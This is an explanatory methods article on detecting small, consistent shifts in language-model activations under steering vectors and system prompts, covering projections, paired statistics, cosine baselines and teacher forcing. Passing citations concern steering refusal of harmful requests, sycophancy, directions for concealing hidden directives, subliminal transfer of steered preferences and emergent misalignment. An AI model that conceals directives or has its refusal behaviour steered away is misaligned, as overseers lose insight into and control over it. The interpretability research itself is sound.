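# Detecting small, consistent shifts in language model activations under steering and prompting

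## What an activation shift is and when it counts as small

An activation shift is the difference between the numbers a language model computes internally for the same input under two conditions. The conditions may differ in an instruction that precedes the input, or in a vector that a researcher adds to the model's internal state while it runs. Some shifts are large and obvious. Others are much smaller than the variation between ordinary inputs, yet point the same way on nearly every input, and are easy to overlook or overinterpret. Judging whether a shift is small requires knowing what the numbers are, how an intervention changes them, and what to compare the change with.

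### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that every token carries a running total through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream: the original token vector plus the output of all the layers so far. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, in the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*,

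$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

From here on, "activation" means the vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at token $i$ draws only on that token and the ones before it. An instruction at the start of a prompt can therefore change the activations of every later token, and only the last token's activation can depend on the whole input.

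The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

After the last layer the model rescales the token's vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

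$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Only differences between logits count. Adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing, while raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds between the two by about 2.7. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Whatever an activation shift does to the model's behaviour, it does by changing logits, either at the current token or at a later one.

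### Two ways to move an activation

Steering changes activations directly. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. One collects a set of texts $D_+$ that have some property and a set $D_-$ that lack it, records the activation of each text at the chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

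$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $D_+$ holds harmful requests and $D_-$ holds harmless ones. The result is a direction along which one can push the model towards or away from treating a request as harmful. Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies from text to text but occurs equally in both sets. It keeps what differs systematically between the sets, including differences the researcher did not intend, such as text length.

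Earlier researchers who altered activations found their vectors with a trained classifier or by gradient search. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's was enough, even with a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding the paper's wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

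Prompting changes the model's input without altering its computation. Later tokens attend to the added tokens, and the attention output enters the later tokens' residual streams. The same question therefore produces different activations after different instructions.

Recent work treats prompting as a form of steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) let a model write a response under an instruction, then compute the activations of the response tokens twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it. The difference at each token is the vector that the instruction in effect added. In Llama-3.2-3B, with an instruction to be sycophantic, that vector was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same $\alpha v$ at every token, so at best it roughly imitates what a prompt does.

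Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head with the rest of the context held fixed, changing the vector of one existing token can exactly reproduce the output that an extra prompt token would have caused. The match holds for a family of attending tokens and worsens outside it, and longer prompts generally make it harder to maintain. They do not claim an equivalence for a whole model. Bigelow and colleagues propose, more abstractly, that steering changes the model's prior belief in a concept, that examples in the prompt supply evidence for it, and that the two effects add on a log-odds scale. Fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, their formula predicted held-out answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas. Prompting and steering remain different interventions, but the same measurement can be used for both.

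### The shift and its projection

Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the activations for input $i$ at the same layer and token under conditions A and B. The activation shift is

$$\delta_i = h_i^B - h_i^A.$$

This is a vector with thousands of entries, and for most purposes one wants a single number. Projection supplies it. The projection of an activation on a direction $v$ is $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, which says how far the activation lies along $v$, and the shift in projection is

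$$\Delta_i = \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses this formula to follow an injected vector through a model's layers. For example, if each activation has two numbers and $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, then $h^A = (10, 5)$ and $h^B = (11, 5)$ have projections of 10.0 and 10.6. The shift has length 1, but $\Delta$ is only 0.6 because the projection discards the part of the shift at right angles to $v$. A large shift can therefore give a $\Delta$ near zero if it is nearly at right angles to $v$.

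When a researcher steers a model by adding $\alpha v$ at a layer, the projection on $v$ at that layer rises by exactly $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$ on every input. This shift is perfectly consistent, but it only confirms that the vector was added. Experiments are needed to find out how the addition affects later layers.

Unlike steering with a constant vector, prompting doesn't necessarily shift the activations for every input in the same way. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) recorded six models' activations for the same texts or images after different prompts, and asked how complex a map must be to turn one set of activations into the other. The simplest map they considered adds one constant vector to the activations for every input. Combined with a rotation and a uniform rescaling, this shift explained much of the change on held-out inputs. But they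 needed a map that also mixes dimensions to come close to reproducing how the second prompt organised the inputs for its task. A prompt's effect is therefore partly a shift common to all inputs and partly a change that depends on the input.

The choice of token also matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measures the activation at the last token of the prompt, where it reflects the full context and none of the answer. Once the model starts to write, the two conditions generally produce different text, so a fair comparison needs matched decoding. The strict form of this is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the same answer under both conditions.

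### Small compared with what

The most obvious way to judge the size of a shift is to compare it with the length of the activation itself. By that measure, almost all shifts of interest are fairly small. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment on steering a vision-language model with fear, reports average activation lengths between about 244 and 391 at three layers. The difference of means between threatening and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59, or roughly a seventh of the activation's length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found ratios between 0.12 and 0.27 for concept directions in Qwen3 models, with no clean trend with model size. Activation lengths also vary with depth and between model families, so a shift's absolute length means little without the length of the activation it is added to. For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance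 Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) states steering strength as a fraction of the current activation's length.

For prompts, the ratio depends heavily on the layer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's measure of prompt-induced change was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in the early layers and grew almost steadily with depth, to between 10⁻¹ and 1 at the top.

The length of a shift is a poor guide to its importance, because a shift that is small relative to the whole activation can be large along one direction. If an activation of length 300 with 4,096 entries were spread evenly over its dimensions, it would have only $300/\sqrt{4096} \approx 4.7$ units along each. A 2-unit shift along one dimension would then be under 1% of the activation's length but over 40% of its component in that dimension. Real activations are not spread evenly, so these figures only indicate the order of magnitude.

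The size of a shift can also be judged against how much the projection varies between inputs. It varies because activations carry the content of the input, and inputs differ a great deal. If a shift is small compared with this variation, the projections from the two conditions overlap almost entirely, and a single value is not enough to tell which condition it came from. The shift may still occur on nearly every input. For example, if a hundred adults are measured barefoot and again with insoles one centimetre thick, the two lists of heights look much the same because adult heights vary by many centimetres, yet every person is taller in the second list. Subtracting each person's barefoot height from their height with insoles removes the differences between people and leaves the effect of the insoles.

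The algebra is the standard one for paired comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to benchmark scores, but it holds for any two numbers per input:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B - A) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

If both conditions have the same spread $s$ across inputs and correlate at $\rho$, the differences between them have a spread of $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho = 0.98$, that is $0.2s$. An average shift of $0.25s$ would then be larger than the spread of the differences, and if the differences are normally distributed, about 89% of inputs would move in the same direction. With $\rho = 0.5$, the same average shift would move only about 60% of inputs in the same direction. Consistency therefore depends on how strongly the two conditions are correlated across inputs and cannot be determined from the average shift alone.

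Pairing makes smaller differences detectable, according to Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, the difference must be 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired test. When pairing is combined with averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points is enough.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed 30 early-layer activations of Gemma-2-9B along meaningful directions, such as one for wealth, and along random ones, and measured how far the activations in a late layer moved. This distance varied so much between the 30 starting points that they left error bands off their plot. Most of the variation was common to all directions, so it cancelled when they compared directions from the same starting point. In those comparisons, the meaningful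 direction had the larger effect in at least 63% of cases at every size of push, and the median difference was reliably above zero.

The third way to measure a shift is by how much it changes the model's output, which its size on the other two measures does not determine. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space where small changes barely alter the output, separated by sharp boundaries where equally small changes alter it a lot. The effect also depends on the shift's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that output probabilities were up to about 70 times as sensitive in the most responsive directions as in the least responsive ones. Bigelow and colleagues also predict and observe points at which a slight change in steering strength or in the number of examples flips the model's behaviour.

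The same shift in activations can also affect a model's outputs differently from sample to sample. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering vectors raised the average logit difference in favour of the target behaviour, but between 29% and 43% of samples moved the opposite way, even though all samples within a dataset received the same vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions.

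### The running example

The numbers from here on come from an invented experiment. A researcher has 100 questions and two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's question. The "cautious" prompt tells the model to be careful and mention risks, while the neutral prompt gives an unrelated instruction. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each question starts at the same position in the input under both prompts.

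The researcher also has a caution direction, a difference of means computed from texts other than these 100 questions, and projects the activations at one layer onto it. Each question gives two projections, one per prompt, and their difference is $\Delta_i$. Under the neutral prompt, the projections have a standard deviation of 4.0 units across the 100 questions. This spread comes from the questions' topics. Under either prompt, a question about mixing household cleaners will probably lie several units further along the direction than one about the capital of Peru.

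## Choose the direction, layer, tokens and scale

### Fix the direction on separate data

The caution direction in the running example comes from texts outside the 100 test questions. Suppose the researcher had instead taken the average difference between the two prompts on those same questions, $\bar\delta$, and used it as the direction. The mean shift would then be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot \bar\delta}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert} = \lVert \bar\delta \rVert .$$

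A length cannot be negative, so practically any two prompts would produce a positive shift, including two that had nothing to do with caution.

Measuring the shift on the same inputs used to compute the direction can produce a very large artefact. Suppose the differences $\delta_i$ are pure noise, independent across inputs, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $n$ dimensions. Their average over $N$ inputs has length about $\sigma\sqrt{n/N}$, while their projections onto that average have a spread of about $\sigma$. With $n = 4{,}096$ and $N = 100$, the mean shift would be 6.4 times the spread, and all 100 inputs would move the same way. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which shrinks the artefact but doesn't remove it. Noise confined to 60 dimensions would give a ratio of about 0.77 and move roughly 78% of inputs the same way, which looks just like a small,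 consistent shift. On fresh inputs, the average shift along the same direction would be near zero.

When inputs are scarce, cross-validation serves the same purpose. Cheng and Kriegeskorte divided their texts and images into five parts, fitted each map between prompts on four of them and scored it on the fifth. On the held-out part, a more flexible map can score worse than a simpler one, which is a sign that the flexible map has fitted noise.

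Another safeguard is to predict the sign of the shift on unseen cases. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a direction meant to track the costs of two kinds of error. If it does track them, a larger penalty for missed cases should raise new patients' projections onto the direction, and a larger penalty for false alarms should lower them. A direction fitted to noise in the training patients could pass both tests only by chance. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, also recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every direction before they saw any test output, so that nobody could adjust a direction afterwards unnoticed.

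### Choose the layer

At the layer where a researcher injects a vector, the shift is there by construction. Later layers are more informative, but part of the shift there is automatic too, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. If $w$ is the direction used for reading the shift at a later layer, the shift in projection is

$$\Delta = \frac{\alpha\, v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert} + \frac{r \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

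where $r$ is the total change in what the layers in between add to the stream. Only the second term reflects the model's response to the injection. The researcher knows $\alpha$, $v$ and $w$, and can subtract the first term. If the vector goes in at several layers, each injection adds such a term. It usually makes sense to compute $w$ afresh at the later layer from the original contrasting texts, since the model may encode the same contrast along a different direction there.

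Prompting adds nothing directly to the activations at later tokens, but it complicates the choice of layer. Raw change in activations grows with depth, so picking the layer with the largest change tends to select one near the output, whatever the prompts are about.

The best layer depends on the property and the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests whether a prompt's activations predict how strongly it brings back a behaviour that training had suppressed. For broadly harmful behaviour, the prediction was best at layer 16 in a 7-billion-parameter model and layer 32 in a 14-billion-parameter one. For writing in capital letters, it was best at layers 27 and 47 in the same models, close to the output. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues' procedure selected layer 20 for continuing English text in French and layer 28 for detoxification. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite,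 it selected layers 24 and 18. The order reversed between models, so a layer that worked best in one experiment may not be best in another.

A search over layers also needs its own data, because picking the layer with the largest effect inflates the estimate. The best of 32 independent noise measurements is on average about two standard errors above zero. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it is always upward. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* ran its layer sweep on a held-out set of prompts, and Luo and colleagues chose their layers from the data used to build the directions.

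### Choose the tokens

The last prompt token is the safest default. In a chat model it normally belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it is the same token for every question under both prompts, and token identity doesn't contribute to the difference in activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte read activations there because that is where the model selects a continuation.

The last prompt token is the wrong place to measure the shift in some steering experiments. Luo and colleagues, for example, add their vector only to tokens after the prompt. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the shift at the last prompt token is exactly zero, however strongly the vector changes the answer.

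The first response tokens are closer to the behaviour of interest, and they capture steering that begins after the prompt. But the activation at the first response token depends on which word the model generated. If the cautious prompt makes the model open with "Before" and the neutral one makes it open with "Mix", part of the measured difference comes from those two words.

Averaging over the whole response reduces noise from individual tokens, but it can dilute the shift if much of it occurs on only some tokens, as Heyman and Vandeputte found. For example, a shift of 2 units on 20 tokens of a 200-token answer, with no shift on the rest, averages 0.2 units. A response average is also hard to interpret without teacher forcing.

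In a 32-layer model, three token choices per layer give 96 possible measurements, and the researcher should specify one in advance. The running example uses the last prompt token at layer 16.

### Compare the measures

Three common measures of a shift describe different properties of it. The table applies them to the earlier two-number example, with $h^A = (10, 5)$ and $v = (3, 4)$, first for a shift of $(1, 0)$ and then for one twice as long.

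| Measure | Formula | Shift (1, 0) | Shift (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $\delta \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$ | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cosine similarity | $\delta \cdot v / (\lVert \delta \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Normalised squared distance | $\lVert \delta \rVert^2 / \lVert h^A \rVert^2$ | 0.008 | 0.032 |

A projection's units are hard to interpret on their own, so it helps to report the shift alongside the spread across inputs. In the running example, a mean shift of 1.0 unit would be a quarter of the 4.0-unit spread between questions.

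Cosine similarity measures how well the shift's direction matches $v$ and ignores its length, so a tiny shift can have a cosine of 1. Some studies instead take the cosine between the two activations, which is less sensitive to small shifts. If an activation of length 300 moves by 30 units at right angles to itself, its cosine with the original is still 0.995.

Normalised squared distance needs no direction at all. Over many inputs, Cheng and Kriegeskorte divide the summed squared lengths of the shifts by the summed squared lengths of the original activations. Because of the squaring, a value of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about a tenth of the activation's length. The measure also mixes movement that all inputs share with movement that differs between them:

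$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i - \bar\delta \rVert^2 .$$

Only the first term on the right measures a common shift. The second can be large even when the inputs scatter in all directions.

The raw distance reveals little about content, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte's comparison of six kinds of prompt pair shows. The largest change came from switching between an irrelevant question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and a question about the text, such as which emotion it expresses, while the smallest came from switching between two specific questions about the same attribute, such as whether the text expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness. Moving from geography to emotion probably is a big change of task, so the distance reflects how different the two prompts are overall, and a researcher interested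 in how the model represents joy would learn little from it. In the running example, a researcher would learn almost nothing about caution from a large distance between the cautious prompt and an unrelated neutral one, and would need a direction and control prompts to study it.

### Give every cosine a floor and a ceiling

The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has an expected value of 0 and a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we rotate the axes so that one direction is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the cosine is the first entry of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's $n$ entries sum to 1, so each square averages $1/n$. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 between random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B, which matches the formula for that model's 5,120 dimensions.

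This floor is too low for most comparisons because real activations share a few dominant directions. When Luo and colleagues drew random directions from the eight dimensions along which activations varied most, the standard deviation of the cosine rose to 0.34. That is close to the $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$ expected if the steering vector lay entirely within those eight dimensions.

They also rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of texts after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Although the swaps made the labels meaningless, the standard deviation was 0.58, and a quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Their approximation for this spread is

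$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

where $d_i$ is the activation difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't automatically help. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. A cosine of 0.5 between two directions built from the same pairs can therefore be weak evidence that they share a meaning.

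Overlap in the data also raises cosines. Braun measures how well a steering vector represents its data by the mean cosine between the vector and the individual differences used to compute it. Because the vector is the average of these differences, 100 differences of pure noise would still score about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, found that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same speakers for both. In text, shared questions or templates could also inflate similarity.

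The ceiling is also lower than one might expect. Two estimates of the same direction from different samples won't have a cosine of 1, because each contains sampling error. If the true direction has length $L$ and the error in each estimate has squared length $E$, their cosine is about

$$\frac{L^2}{L^2 + E}.$$

The usual way to find this ceiling is to split one dataset in half, estimate the direction from each half and take the cosine between the two directions.

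*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) uses both limits to compare a direction for concealing harmless instructions with one for concealing harmful instructions. In the model MiniMax-M2.5, the cosine between them was 0.804 with all the data. Random directions gave an absolute cosine of about 0.03 at the 95th percentile, and split halves of a single dataset gave 0.82 to 0.88. The 0.804 is not directly comparable with the split-half values, because halving the data increases the sampling error. With half-sized samples, the cosine between the two directions was 0.723, with an interval from 0.659 to 0.785. This is far above the random level but below the split-half range, so the directions are very similar but distinguishable.

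In Qwen3-14B, the corresponding cosine was 0.970 and the ceiling was about 0.985. Shi and colleagues treat the two directions as effectively the same, which seems reasonable, although the upper end of the interval around 0.970 is 0.976, slightly below the ceiling.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, some emotion directions were hard to tell apart when the ceiling was low. With different speakers in each half of the data, the "angry" direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from the other, and 0.60 with "surprise". For "happy", the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59, so there would be little basis for calling a shift along that direction happiness rather than surprise. A shift along the "sad" direction would be much easier to name, because its cosine with itself across halves was 0.58 higher than with the nearest other direction.

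### Measure alignment layer by layer

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, combined several of these choices in one score. They steered a "teacher" model with a vector $v_c$ that encoded a preference, for owls for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers and compared its activations before and after, at the last token of each prompt. With $\Delta h^{(\ell)}(p)$ as the shift at layer $\ell$ for prompt $p$, the alignment score is

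$$s^{(\ell)} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \Delta h^{(\ell)}(p),\; v_c\Big).$$

The vector existed before the student's training, so it could not have been fitted to the student's shifts.

The score averages the shifts before taking the cosine, which cancels much of what varies between prompts. Suppose every shift has a common part of length 1 along $v_c$ and an independent random part of length 10 at right angles to it. A single shift then has a cosine of 0.10 with $v_c$, but the average of 100 shifts has a cosine of 0.71. This makes the score good at finding a weak common shift, but you can't tell from a high score how many of the prompts shifted the activations that way. Measuring that needs a separate test of consistency.

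In four models, adding the vector to the teacher gave the student a positive alignment, and subtracting it generally gave a negative one. The layer with the highest alignment also moved deeper when Morgulis and Hewitt began steering the teacher at a deeper layer. These patterns are stronger evidence than the size of the score alone. A dominant direction shared by all activations could raise the cosine, but would not be expected to make its sign change with the steering. As an upper reference, Morgulis and Hewitt computed the same score for the teacher during steering.

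They also checked whether the shift depended on the type of prompt. They used direct questions about the preference ("What is your favorite animal?"), requests for number sequences like those in the training data, and unrelated questions, such as how to defrost a freezer. The peak alignment was strong for all three types, which suggests that the student was not simply preparing to answer "owl". Taking the peak over layers inflates the values somewhat, but it does so for every type.

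### Name the direction with care

A direction that changes behaviour as intended is not necessarily the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the logits is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is a matrix that gives the change in each logit per unit change in each entry of the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

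$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, so there would be infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The argument requires that such a $v_0$ exists. A model has far more possible tokens than dimensions in its activations, so every direction could in principle have some effect through $J$. $J$ also changes with the prompt, and $v_0$ would need to have no effect for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inactive dimensions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they haven't shown that these dimensions have no effect through $J$. With only 200 prompts, most of 4,096 dimensions would show no variation in any model.

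Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 to 0.13. They also compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance in the same data. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that both barely affected a trait would also produce similar scores, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

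Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length did change the logits, however. In Qwen2.5-3B, it moved them about as far as the steering vector had. This was about 0.7 times the distance between the effects of the steering vector and a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise how small that ratio is, but it is what we would expect from geometry, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart and $1/\sqrt{2}$ is 0.71. The ratios for Llama-3.1-8B were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so there may be a real effect in that model. The experiments support the narrower claim that different vectors can produce similar trait scores while changing the model's output in other ways.

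Luo and colleagues also found support for this claim. They scaled 960 alternative directions so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, then measured how much each changed the model's score for preferring the truth over the user's opinion. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.5 had 85%. The opposite vector moved the score the other way, so direction mattered, but a wide range of directions worked. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

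Morgulis and Hewitt provide a partial counterexample. They trained a new vector on the teacher's number sequences without access to the original vector. For nine animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the new and original vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Outputs can therefore contain a lot of information about the vector used to produce them, at least when one knows how it was applied and has 10,000 samples. In preliminary tests, the method failed when the preference came from a prompt instead of a vector.

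"Caution direction" is shorthand for the average difference in activations between two particular sets of texts, at a particular layer and token. A shift along it shows that the activations moved towards the first set, but not that the model represents caution as that direction or that caution changed. If a formality direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the caution direction, a prompt that moved activations 1.0 unit along formality alone would also produce a caution shift of 0.6. The researcher can test for this by building a formality direction from separate texts and projecting the same 100 differences onto it.

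## Hold the text fixed across conditions

Unlike a shift measured at the last prompt token, a shift measured over the model's answer can come from the answer itself. In the running example, the cautious prompt makes the model write about gloves, fumes and open windows. Those words would probably move the activations along the caution direction whatever instruction came before them. If the researcher averages the projections over the answer to each prompt and subtracts one average from the other, the difference mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the words.

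### See how far a few words can move activations

The words in a text can have a large effect on activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers often look for features that are more active in step-by-step reasoning than in other text, and call them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity between the two kinds of text, in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted some into ordinary web text, typically three in a passage of 64 tokens.

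The insertions raised the features' activations by an average Cohen's d of 0.97, so the mean change was about as large as the spread between passages. Averages for single combinations ranged from 0.52 to 1.47. One of the weakest effects was at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, where inserting a few tokens raised the features' average activation from 417 on ordinary passages to 550, nearly matching the average of 558 on real reasoning text.

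These figures are close to a worst case. Ma and colleagues chose tokens known to activate each feature and counted only the most effective way of inserting them. They also scored each passage by the feature's highest activation at any token, so a single word could raise the score, whereas averaging over all tokens would dilute its effect. In two Gemma-2 models, the average d was 0.21 to 0.29. But the researcher in the running example is looking for a 1.0-unit shift against a 4.0-unit spread, which is a d of 0.25, so even this weaker effect would be about as large. A cautious prompt also usually changes far more than three tokens of an answer.

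### State what the decoding matches

Researchers can reduce this problem with matched decoding, but the term has no settled definition. It can mean any of three things.

| Grade | What the conditions share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | Temperature, sampling rule and length limit | The random draws and the text |
| Same seed | The settings and the random numbers | The text, from the first token where the draws disagree |
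| Same tokens | Every token of the answer | Only the prompt or steering vector, and its effect on activations |

Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always takes the top one, which is called greedy decoding. Researchers can't always use the same settings across commercial models. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared models from six developers and had to use each provider's default sampling because several interfaces rejected temperature and seed controls.

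A shared seed gives both conditions the same random numbers, but the two texts usually still diverge. Suppose that at each token there is a 1% chance that the same random number produces different tokens under the two prompts. The chance that a 200-token answer is identical in both conditions is then $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After the first difference, the model is continuing two different texts, so the shared random numbers no longer keep them alike.

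Greedy decoding needs no random numbers. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used it while steering Qwen3-32B towards short-term or long-term choices, so that sampling would not add noise to their results. They repeated the test at a temperature of 0.8 with five answers per prompt, and the effects kept the same order and about the same size. This is a good design for measuring choices.

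Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but the text can still differ between conditions, which changes the activations. If the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny shift can swap them, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Averaging over enough answers would remove sampling noise anyway, but it would not remove a tendency to write more cautious words, because that tendency goes in the same direction on most questions.

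Text generated by greedy decoding changes easily. In one of Jalal-Kamali's control experiments, removing a single random direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one test and 44 of 50 in another. The behaviour under study, asking a clarifying question instead of answering, hardly changed. Jalal-Kamali also writes of the paper's steering runs that with greedy decoding "any difference between outputs is due to α alone", where α is the steering strength. This is correct, but it includes differences in activations that arise because α changed the words. Jalal-Kamali's direction doesn't have this problem because it comes from activations at the last prompt token, before the model has generated any text.

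The text difference between conditions disappears only when the tokens are identical. Teacher forcing makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because the texts fed to the model can still differ. Mráz and Shenk, for example, built their steering direction by feeding the model pairs of different answers, such as one about what a team can deliver in 30 days and one about the position it wants in 10 years. They acknowledge that their direction may therefore include differences in urgency or abstraction. Using different texts is acceptable for building a direction from contrasts, but it would be a poor way to measure what a prompt does.

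### Read one answer under both prompts

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, sets out a procedure called contrastive teacher forcing. It happens to use a contrast close to the running example's, between a "dangerously reckless" writer and a "carefully cautious" one. The model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the procedure has four steps:

1. **Write one answer.** The model answers the user's question by greedy decoding under a neutral system prompt. This prompt asks for a direct and concise answer and doesn't describe the speaker.
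2. **Read it under each prompt.** The model processes the question and that same answer after the reckless prompt, and again after the cautious one. It generates nothing. At each layer of interest, Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens.
3. **Verify the tokens.** Each token has a numerical identifier, and a hash of the list of identifiers must match between the two readings.
4. **Subtract.** The result at layer $\ell$ is

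$$\delta^{(\ell)} = \bar h_{\text{reckless}}^{(\ell)} - \bar h_{\text{cautious}}^{(\ell)}.$$

The third step is needed because text that looks identical can still produce different tokens. A tokeniser may merge the first characters of the answer with the text before them, and a stray space can change the split. One extra token would put every later token out of line with its counterpart.

Nadaf applied the procedure to 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and recorded activations from layers 12 to 35 of the model's 48. Each question had its own pair of descriptions, matched in length.

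Because the answer has the same words in both readings, $\delta$ cannot reflect a difference in what the answer said. It can still reflect other differences between the two system prompts, such as their length, which need separate controls. It also does not show that the model would act differently. Nadaf notes both limitations and uses separate interventions to support the claim about behaviour.

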